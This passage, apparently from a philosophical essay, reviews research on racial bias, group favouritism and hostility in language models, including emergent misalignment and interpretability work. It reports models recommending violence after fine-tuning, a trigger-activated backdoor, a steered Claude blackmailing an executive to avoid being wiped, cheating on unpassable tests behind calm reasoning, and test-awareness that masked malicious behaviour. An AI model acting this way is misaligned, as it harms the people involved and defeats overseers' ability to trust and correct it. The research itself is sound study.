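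The paper defines prejudice as a generally negative and unsubstantiated prejudgement of others. The discount fits this definition in one way, because an outsider with a reputation of 4 has earned that score and the donor treats it as if it were lower. But in a population full of prejudiced groups, outsiders often do refuse to give, so a policy of not giving to them may be well founded. Similarly, a shopkeeper who stops extending credit to a neighbouring town because its residents rarely pay is unfair to the reliable ones, but his judgement has some basis. The agents can't form either kind of judgement, because they copy strategies that have done well and have no beliefs about what outsiders are like.

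The paper also calls prejudice against outsiders "hostility", but that word fits less well. No agent in this model or in Hammond and Axelrod's can spend resources to make an outsider worse off. It can only decline to help, and it then keeps the resources that helping would have used. In the terms of the planner example, an agent could act this way while giving outsiders' welfare no weight. To test for hostility, a modeller would have to let agents spend resources on harming outsiders and see whether they did so when it brought them nothing.

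If a programmer deleted the other ninety-nine agents, the remaining agent would keep its α of 0.75, much as the man in the cabin keeps his contempt. But the man can still say whom he despises and why. The agent's α applied to whichever agents were outside its group, so with the others gone it no longer applies to anyone.

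## Experiments on racial bias and group favouritism in language models

Whitaker and colleagues wrote a level of prejudice into their simulated agents, but researchers studying language models have to infer one from how a model's answers change when they alter a single detail, such as a name or a dialect. Such a change can have several explanations.

The model may have an attitude, meaning here a state that shapes its decisions across many kinds of task. Its answers may also reflect statistical patterns in human text. If writers often put certain names near words for crime, a network that predicts text will tend to do the same. Or the model may recognise the set-up of a well-known psychology experiment and reproduce the published result.

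A bias can be a trace of where it came from and still be an attitude, because an attitude depends on what the bias now does. People also learn contempt from those around them. Imitation is a more direct alternative to attitude as an explanation, because a model that repeats a famous result may not treat anyone that way outside the experiment.

### Judgements about people who speak a dialect

Linguists test what people think of a dialect by playing them recordings in two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method for twelve versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and paired them with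 translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They repeated the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

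The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Across the models, the adjectives for the dialect most resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that American psychologists recorded in 1933, and on average they were even more negative. That comparison is uneven because the psychologists asked people openly about a named group. When the researchers asked the models openly, most gave more favourable answers than people had in any of the surveys.

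The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7 per cent of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1 per cent. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7 per cent of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent for speakers of standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. These trials show little about what a model would do with a full case file, but the gap is hard to justify because the tweet is irrelevant to guilt.

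Whether this is a racist attitude depends partly on how the dialect leads a model to produce insults. If GPT-4 first classified the speaker as Black and then applied what it associates with Black people, it would probably have produced compliments, as it did when the researchers named the race. It may instead associate the dialect directly with the insults, because its training text includes parodies of people who talk that way. Or its training may have suppressed the insults only when a prompt names a race. Hofmann and colleagues can't tell which of these explanations is right, but they report evidence against a simpler one, that the models judge every dialect or every departure from standard English negatively.

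They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rating of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while the average for the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. In a version of the trace explanation, the researchers suggest that developers recognise open racism and remove it from the training data, while subtler forms remain. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites two further causes. African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major training sets, and the models that score answers during preference tuning often give lower scores to texts in the dialect. If so, preference tuning may add to the bias as well as fail to remove it.

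The models in this experiment are now old, but *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) still finds the effect, with larger gaps when a model compares two tweets than when it judges each one alone. Telling the model the name of the dialect also increased the bias, which may mean that naming a dialect doesn't prompt the caution that naming a race does. Training models to give both versions of a tweet the score they had given the standard English one reduced the bias. This fits the trace explanation, but the bias could still have been an attitude before the training, since people can unlearn attitudes too.

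In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the method to judgements about housing and added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They conclude that models have two separate biases, one connected with racial identity and the other with prestige. The distinction matters because a landlord who looks down on Pidgin but not on Nigerian Standard English may be snobbish about language rather than racist, even if most of the people he turns away are Black.

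### Models that pass explicit tests

GPT-4 seldom gives an openly racist answer in standard tests. In one of them, it correctly answered "not enough info" to 98 per cent of the questions that the text left open. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tested it and seven other models with a version of the Implicit Association Test. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two group labels after each. The researchers then calculate a score:

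bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotyping, and 1 is the maximum. In one run, GPT-4 paired all eight unpleasant words, such as "agony" and "awful", with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", for a score of 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1.

Some of the racial bias may come from the colour meanings of "black" and "white", as in "black mood" and "white lie", rather than from associations with people. The bias was strongest when the labels were words like "black" and "dark". It was weaker but still present for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. The models may also be imitating published accounts of the test, because its word list is a classic one that psychologists have used on people. Bai and colleagues partly guarded against this by varying the instructions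 and having a language model write new word lists.

They also gave the models decisions to make. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. This task, too, is based on a famous study, in which researchers sent employers identical applications under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Across the eight models, decisions were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes, which covered race, gender, religion and health.

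When GPT-4 did both tasks, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in its association score. This suggests that a single state influenced both tasks, as the attitude explanation predicts. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so it may only have been keeping its second answer consistent with its first.

The bias was smaller when GPT-4 considered one candidate at a time, much as the dialect bias was smaller when models judged one tweet at a time. A choice between two people can reveal a slight preference that doesn't show up in answers to yes-or-no questions. So the lending agent might treat applicants almost equally when it reads each file alone but much less equally when it ranks them.

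*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran the word test with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning selectively reduced implicit social bias. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that training against open bias may leave the associations in place. People with implicit biases show a similar difference between their stated views and their associations, but Bai and colleagues warn against comparing human and model scores directly, because the human test measures reaction times. They add that an indirect test does not show whether anything in a model or a person is conscious.

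### "We" and "they"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2023), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". They collected two thousand sentences per model and used a separate program to classify each as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher for "they". In human text from the web, the corresponding figures were 68 and 69 per cent. Most models did not differ significantly from the human average. Models tuned to follow instructions generally showed less of this bias.

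The researchers then fine-tuned several smaller models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Afterwards, the odds of a positive sentence were 361 per cent higher for "we", and the odds of a negative sentence were 550 per cent higher for "they". In another trial, they removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the tweets before fine-tuning a small version of GPT-2. The fine-tuned model showed about as much bias as the original GPT-2, or less. This is some of the best evidence for the trace explanation, because the researchers altered the supposed cause and the effect changed too.

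The "We are" completions are weaker evidence of favouritism. A model can complete "We are" without belonging to a group, just as a novelist can write a bigot's speech without agreeing with it. Companies also use "we" to advertise themselves, which may account for part of the difference. For example, one of GPT-2's sentences began "We are a group of talented young people", which sounds more like a recruitment page than an expression of group loyalty.

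### Dividing points between arbitrary groups

The psychologist Henri Tajfel found in 1970 that people favour their own group even when the division is meaningless. Wang, Gu and colleagues repeated his experiment with 64 agents built on language models in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026). They told the agents that they were students at one school and divided them at random into two groups. Each agent then shared points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns of payoffs, and received nothing itself. In one version, the first column gave 18 points to one recipient and 6 to the other, while the middle column gave each 12.

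The agents favoured their own group when the two recipients came from different groups. When both recipients came from the same group, the agents' choices averaged close to the middle column, number 7. Lower numbers in the table mean more favouritism.

| What each gain for one's own group costs the outsider | Average column, both groups agents | Average column, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
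| Half as much | 2.84 | 6.95 |
| The same amount | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Twice as much | 4.67 | 6.73 |

The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told agents that everyone in the other group was human. It returned when agents had reason to doubt this, and someone could give agents false beliefs about who is human. Wang and colleagues infer that models learn intergroup bias from human text and also learn a norm of treating humans fairly, which restrains the bias only while they believe the others are human.

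Imitation is a serious possibility, because the set-up is so close to Tajfel's first experiment, which also involved 64 pupils from one school. But his outsiders were human, so an agent that only repeated his result should have favoured its own group over humans as well. The agents may still have imitated the experiment, but only when nothing in the prompt suggested a test of how AI treats people.

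The results do not look like hostility in the strict sense. An agent that counted outsiders' losses as a gain would have chosen the most lopsided column every time, as would one that wanted to enrich its own group and ignored those losses. The averages instead moved towards the middle as outsiders' losses grew, which suggests that many agents gave outsiders some weight, though a mixture of very different agents could produce the same averages.

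### When favouritism has a price

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, points out that in all the published experiments of this kind on language models that she could find, the deciding agent lost nothing by favouring its group. She tested fifteen OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and three of Anthropic's Claude models. In most runs, a society of eight agents, split into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold, spent ten rounds sharing points. Each agent then made separate one-off decisions under different conditions. She ran four to eight societies per condition.

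When agents could not keep any points, a group label alone often led them to give their own group several more points out of ten. Among the twelve models with a large effect, the median gap fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points. What agents had seen their groups do then mattered more. To test this, Chen gave agents invented records of the ten rounds. In the table, a positive number means the agent gave more to its own group, and a negative number means it gave more to the other.

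| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving has a cost | Record: each group favours itself | Record: everyone shares evenly | Record: own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

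GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the societies ran freely, so it would have passed an ordinary test. It favoured its own group only after seeing others do so. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards its own group.

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have observed and have no fixed preference for their own group. She also argues that an agent repeating Tajfel's result would not favour the other group just because members of its own group had done so. This is a good reply to the charge that models only repeat his experiment. But conformity is just as famous in psychology, so the agents could be repeating that research instead, or they may just be continuing the pattern in the record.

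The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to a member of their own group who had been stingy, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Prejudice typically makes people slow to credit an individual's good record. Because the stronger models' favouritism gave way so easily, it looks more like a guess about strangers than prejudice.

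However, someone who discriminates only to conform may still be racist. Imagine a clerk who turns Black customers away because his colleagues do, but would serve them if his colleagues did. On Garcia's account, the clerk's willingness to go along may itself show that he cares too little about those customers. A machine that copies its surroundings could be fair in one bank and discriminate in another, so we couldn't tell from a test in the first how it would behave in the second.

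The size of these effects depends on wording, especially in smaller models. In GPT-4.1-mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of history from 3.8 points to −0.1. The groups were also arbitrary, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with race, whose long history is already in the training text. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) comes a little closer to real groups by giving agents personas and grouping those with similar personas.

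### How many lives for one life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have value systems that go beyond parroting their training data. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and asked which of the two they preferred. They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would account for the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

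P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This supports the attitude explanation, because the same ranking predicts answers in a different format.

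To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. American lives ranked below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives ranked below Pakistani ones. The same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

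Because of the logarithm, a modest change in the model's choices can turn a shocking ratio into a much milder one. As an invented example, suppose a is 0.5 and one Japanese life has 1.15 more utility than one American life. Then 0.5 × ln(N) must equal 1.15, so N is about 10. If the gap were half as large, N would be only about 3.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences stay the same when the task changes. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between 50 outcomes, both without a task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and outcomes about human life were among the less stable. For the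 median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

In a related experiment on which countries a model preferred, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons for one Llama model. Paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in only 10 per cent, and changing the setting that controls randomness did so in 5 per cent, about what chance would produce.

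These results do not directly refute the ten-to-one figure. Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and their ratio divides one utility by another, whereas Mazeika and colleagues counted the lives needed to make two utilities equal. Trhlik and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Still, if the answers depend this much on the task, we can't safely assume that the ten-to-one figure describes how GPT-4o values American lives wherever it is used.

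Even if the ratio were stable, it would show only that GPT-4o valued lives unequally by nationality, which is not the same as race. It would not show hostility to Americans, because GPT-4o treats saving them as good. The order is also hard to explain as a simple trace of the training text, since one might expect text written largely by Americans to favour American lives. Later training, or a rule such as helping people in poorer countries, could have changed the order, though Japan's high rank doesn't fit that rule.

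### Tests that would separate the explanations

A stable result is informative only if the explanations disagree about what should stay the same.

| Change to the experiment | If the bias is an attitude | If it is only a trace tied to certain words | If it is imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise the set-up so that it resembles no published study | The bias remains | It remains if the same words do | It disappears |
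| Indicate the same race by name, dialect or direct statement | Treatment changes in the same direction each time | It varies with how writers use each cue | It appears mainly with cues from famous studies |
| Use unrelated tasks, and make discrimination costly | The bias remains in most of them | It appears only where the task calls up similar text | It fades as the task becomes less familiar |
| Retrain without descriptions of psychology experiments | The bias remains | It remains | It disappears |

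A dispositionalist would count a model's bias as an attitude if it appeared on all these tests, even if it began as a trace. None of the published experiments described here applies all of the tests to racial bias in one model.

GPT-4's answers about dialect fit poorly with a single attitude towards Black people, because they went from insults to praise when the researchers named the race. People can also praise a minority in public and avoid its members in private, and we usually treat the private conduct as better evidence of their attitude. But such people know in both cases whom they are dealing with. To test whether the lending agent can identify applicants' race, researchers could ask it in separate runs to guess each applicant's race from a letter. If its guesses were no better than chance and it still charged speakers of the dialect more, its bias would concern the dialect, and Scott's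 definition of a racist attitude would not apply. If it guessed well and, among applicants who all wrote in the same dialect, charged higher rates to those it guessed were Black, a racist attitude would be the better explanation.

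## Experiments on hostility to people and animals in language models

A model can offer one group worse terms without expressing hostility to anyone. In 2025, however, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could lead it to write that AI should enslave humanity. They called the effect emergent misalignment, since AI researchers call a system misaligned when its behavior conflicts with what its developers intended. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

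### From insecure code to hostile answers

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code that an attacker could exploit, without mentioning the flaw. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the *Nature* article, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model sometimes said that humans should be subservient to AI when asked for philosophical reflections, and it sometimes recommended violence in answer to other questions.

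The 20 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often such a model would be hostile in ordinary conversation, because the researchers selected the questions. But the rise from zero still needs explaining, since the training examples were about programming. According to an English press release from Nature Asia, the effect also occurred in a model from Alibaba Cloud, and it remains unclear how bad behaviour spreads from one task to others.

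Training on insecure code alone does not cause the effect. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and that model did not become hostile. In the examples that did produce hostility, the assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. Another model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present.

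Researchers at OpenAI found the same pattern outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in every subject produced broad misalignment, while correct advice in the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of safety training can't fully explain it.

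The OpenAI team also trained a model called o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training favours those that get a high score. They rewarded wrong answers, and o3-mini too became broadly misaligned. A score contains much less information than a written example, so the team suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents.

Their measure of misalignment is broader than hostility to people. It covers any answer that shows malicious intent to harm or control humans or promotes illegal or unethical acts, and only about three of its 44 prompts ask for opinions about humans. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Such advice disregards the victims, but it does not present their losses as a benefit.

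Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. The effect is also easier to reverse than human hatred usually is. When Wang and colleagues gave a model trained on insecure code 35 short steps of further training on secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5 per cent were.

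### What models write about animals and what they choose

Most of these results concern what a model writes, and a model that recommends violence in conversation might not choose a violent plan if it had to act. Research on models' attitudes to animals has begun to separate what they write from how they act. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė and colleagues tested models for speciesism, or discrimination on the basis of species. On SpeciesismBench, a part of their test with 1,003 statements, the models usually recognised speciesist statements but seldom judged them wrong.

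On a questionnaire that psychologists use with people, most models scored as slightly less speciesist than the average human participant. But when they had to choose between saving one human and several animals, they chose the human more often than people did. They tended to prefer an animal when the researchers described it as more capable than the human, so they may have been responding to mental capacity more than to species. The models only stated whom they would save, and their answers did not affect how any animal was treated.

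The models often elaborated on statements that rationalised harm to pigs, cows and chickens, sometimes with euphemisms, but almost always refused to do so for cats, dogs and dolphins. Human writing contains the same distinction, so it seems more likely to come from the training text than from a separate view about pigs. Pigs may still be harmed if a farmer follows the model's advice.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes two other benchmarks, both of which score only text. ANIMA scores moral reasoning about animals on thirteen dimensions, using both ethical questions and neutral ones that happen to affect animals. MANTA includes an animal welfare issue in an everyday request to see whether the model raises it unprompted, then pushes back in three scripted rounds to see whether the model keeps its position. The paper itself gives models a travel agent's tools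 and tests whether concern for animals affects what they do when the user hasn't mentioned it.

An agent that books a bullfight for a tourist who asked for local entertainment is probably not hostile to bulls. It may be indifferent to them or only weakly concerned. To test for hostility, researchers would have to see whether it still chooses the bullfight when an equally suitable flamenco show is available.

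### Finding and changing a direction

Each layer of a language model turns every token of the text it processes into a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that certain directions in this space correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic named these directions persona vectors.

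The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one. Researchers start with a description of a trait in ordinary language and use it to obtain two groups of answers, one that shows the trait and one that does not. They record the model's activations for both groups and subtract one average from the other:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

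To steer the model, they add a multiple α of this vector to its activations while it is writing:

new activation = old activation + α × persona vector

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it, without retraining. In an invented two-dimensional example, the average activations are (5, 2) for malicious answers and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The vector is then (4, 0), and steering with α at 0.5 adds 2 to the first number of each activation and leaves the second unchanged. Researchers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie in this direction.

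The subtraction cancels what the two groups of answers share, such as their topic, but leaves any differences besides malice. If the malicious answers are also more theatrical, the vector will partly represent theatricality, and steering with it may make the model write like a stage villain.

The OpenAI team worked in the opposite order, starting from models that had already become misaligned and looking for what had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few of about 2.1 million components, each with its own direction. They ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 components whose activity had risen most. They strengthened these one at a time in the original GPT-4o, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent, and found the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Weakening these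 ten in the fine-tuned models made misaligned answers less common.

Finally, they read the texts that activated each component most. The component with the strongest effect was activated mainly by quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other components were related to sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona component perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. The component also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

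This is stronger causal evidence than probes for belief often provide, because the intervention works in both directions and in several models. Wang and colleagues interpret the component as representing "a simulated character with consistent traits". Their explanation does not require the model to feel malice. They propose that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever characters make the bad answers more probable, so those characters' other habits also appear in unrelated conversations.

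### Emotion-like representations

Hostile people are often angry, and Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something like anger in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns also common in neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user said they felt great.

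To test how the "hostile" vector affected Claude's preferences, the researchers had Claude choose between 64 activities in pairs and gave each activity a score like a chess rating. Activities that activated the vector more tended to score lower, and adding the vector to the activations for an activity lowered its score by 303 points on average. A gentle person also thinks of hostility when someone proposes a cruel prank, and turns it down for that reason. A representation of hostility is therefore not enough to show that a model is hostile.

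In another experiment, Claude played an AI that reads a company's emails and learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. When researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, Claude blackmailed Kyle in 72 per cent of runs. It never did so when they weakened that vector or strengthened the "calm" vector. The interventions were only 0.05 times the typical size of an activation.

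A small amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but at a strength of 0.1 Claude tended to reveal the affair to the whole company, and so lost its leverage over Kyle. Claude had threatened Kyle in order to survive, whereas revealing the affair hurt him and did nothing to save Claude, which makes it the closest thing in these experiments to hostility in the strict sense. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the disclosure to extreme anger disrupting Claude's planning. This explanation doesn't rule out hostility, since people in a rage can also ruin their own plans to hurt someone, but an agent that can no longer plan may not be acting for any reason.

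An emotion vector can change a model's behaviour without any visible emotion. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent across the range of strengths. In one example, the model's written reasoning stayed calm while it cheated.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions". By this they mean that internal representations of an emotion produce patterns of expression and behaviour like those of a person who has it. They say that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience, and that the mechanisms may be quite different from those in a brain. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, also thinks it debatable whether we can learn about emotion in biological brains from such results.

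An important difference from human hatred, which is a lasting state, is that the vectors follow whichever emotion matters to the current passage of text, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or Claude. The researchers looked for activity that continuously represented one speaker's emotional state and found none that held up in ordinary documents. Claude might store such a state in a form their methods missed, perhaps by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation, but there is little evidence so far of a lasting grudge.

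### A workspace, with or without experience

A hostile state that involves no feeling might still be access-conscious in Block's sense, meaning that the model could use it freely in reasoning and action. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looked for states that Claude models can use in this way. It started from global workspace theory, according to which the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to them.

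Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures what a model is ready to say. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when one slightly changes each number in another. For each layer ℓ the researchers calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ for the token in position t, and t′ is that position or any later one. They averaged over a thousand texts, so that the result reflects what an activation generally disposes the model to say and not what it happens to say in one text. They then converted the result into scores for every token in the model's vocabulary. The tokens' directions make up what they call the J-space, and only a few are strongly active at a time.

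When researchers replaced the active concept "ant" with "spider" while Claude was working out how many legs an animal has, its answer changed from 6 to 8. In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". Claude named the language as French and gave the franc as the old currency, but kept writing in Spanish. Flexible reasoning, unlike routine skills, appears to depend on the J-space. Anthropic reports that without the J-space, Claude could still converse normally but lost its higher cognitive functions.

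Malice can also appear in the J-space. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens picked up words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of answers, even when the answers looked unremarkable. The model seems to have had something like a deceptive intention that it could use in its reasoning. However, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space, as other routine processing does. An agent could then treat people badly without the lens detecting any ill will, much as a person may act on an implicit bias without noticing it.

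Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. Anthropic invited outside comments, and the commentators disagree about what the result implies. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory, write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering the workspace. They think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness, but they stress that it has no body to give pleasure or pain signals and no lasting memory of events. If they are right, Claude could be conscious to some degree without being sentient.

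Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of AI consciousness, are more cautious in the same collection. They find strong evidence that some of a model's representations are available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, as they would in a workspace, because each might become available through a different mechanism. They count the findings as evidence of access consciousness to the extent that there is a workspace, but remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. The findings make hostility easier to attribute to a machine if hostility needs only a reason to harm someone that is available for reasoning and action, but they don't settle whether a machine could be hostile if hostility has to be felt.

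### Hostility or the portrayal of a hostile character

When GPT-4o writes, after training on insecure code, that humans should serve AI, it might be playing a character, as an actor playing Iago can say hateful things about Othello without hating anybody. Much of the evidence supports this reading. The component that best controlled GPT-4o's misaligned answers responded to disreputable speakers, including fictional ones, and the answers it produced sounded like a cartoon villain's. When the OpenAI team rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona or one called "AntiGPT". Sofroniew and colleagues likewise compare the Assistant, the character that answers users, to one in a novel that the language model is writing.

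Portrayal also explains how training on bad Python code could lead a model to express contempt for humans, even though such code seems unlikely to give anyone a grievance against them. If the model has to predict what an assistant that secretly sabotages its users would say next, contempt is a reasonable guess, because such characters in books and films often have it. This would also explain why the same code didn't make the model hostile when the user had asked for it for a class.

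An actor who plays Iago, however, has a life outside the play. That life shows his real attitudes, which explain why he took the part. It is unclear whether a fine-tuned model has anything similar. If the villainous persona determines the model's answers and also its actions whenever it has tools, the model has no separate attitudes that could prevent the harm. On a functional account of attitudes, hostility can begin as imitation, just as a racial attitude can begin as a trace of human text, provided that the resulting state now reliably steers the model's choices towards harm.

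The experiment on cheating adds to this argument. An actor's performance is normally visible to the audience, but the "desperate" vector changed what Claude did while its text stayed calm, so the state, whatever it was, affected more than Claude's dialogue.

A defender of the portrayal reading can answer that GPT-4o, like an actor offstage, often behaves without hostility. It gave acceptable answers to the selected questions about 80 per cent of the time, and the model with a trigger showed hostility only when the trigger was present. A person who hated humanity would normally still hate it from one conversation to the next. On this view, the hostility belongs at most to a character that the model sometimes produces, and the model as a whole has no settled attitude.

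Gurnee and colleagues found that a model has a workspace before developers train it as an assistant, but that this workspace does not seem to favour any point of view. Later training gives it the Assistant's point of view, so reactions such as concern for safety appear while the model is still reading a user's message. If hostility requires a point of view, the hostility would more plausibly belong to the Assistant than to the bare network. This weakens the comparison with an actor, because there may be no performer with a different point of view behind the Assistant.

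The same research suggests a way to tell the readings apart. When a trained model plays a character other than Claude, the lens sometimes shows the word "fictional" while the model writes, as if part of its processing labelled the words as somebody else's. Researchers could look for this label in models with emergent misalignment. If it appeared with their hostile answers, the comparison with an actor would fit. Its absence would be weaker evidence against the comparison, because the lens detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and fine-tuning might have removed the label without changing anything else.

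The label can also mean that a model represents its situation as a possible test. In some of Gurnee and colleagues' safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, and removing them made the model act maliciously when it otherwise had not. A researcher who found the label would therefore still need to know how the model behaved without it. If the model kept harming people after the label was removed, and gave up another goal to do so, it would be hard to say why it wasn't hostile, unless hostility has to be felt.

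Portrayal currently seems the better explanation for the hostile answers that Betley and colleagues reported, because those answers are mostly statements, vary from question to question and disappear after a little ordinary training. That explanation is less convincing for an agent that acts with tools over a long period. A model that has played a villain in every transaction has at least the villain's dispositions, just as a swindler who has pretended to be a friend for twenty years may have become a real friend.

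## Cases from systems in use

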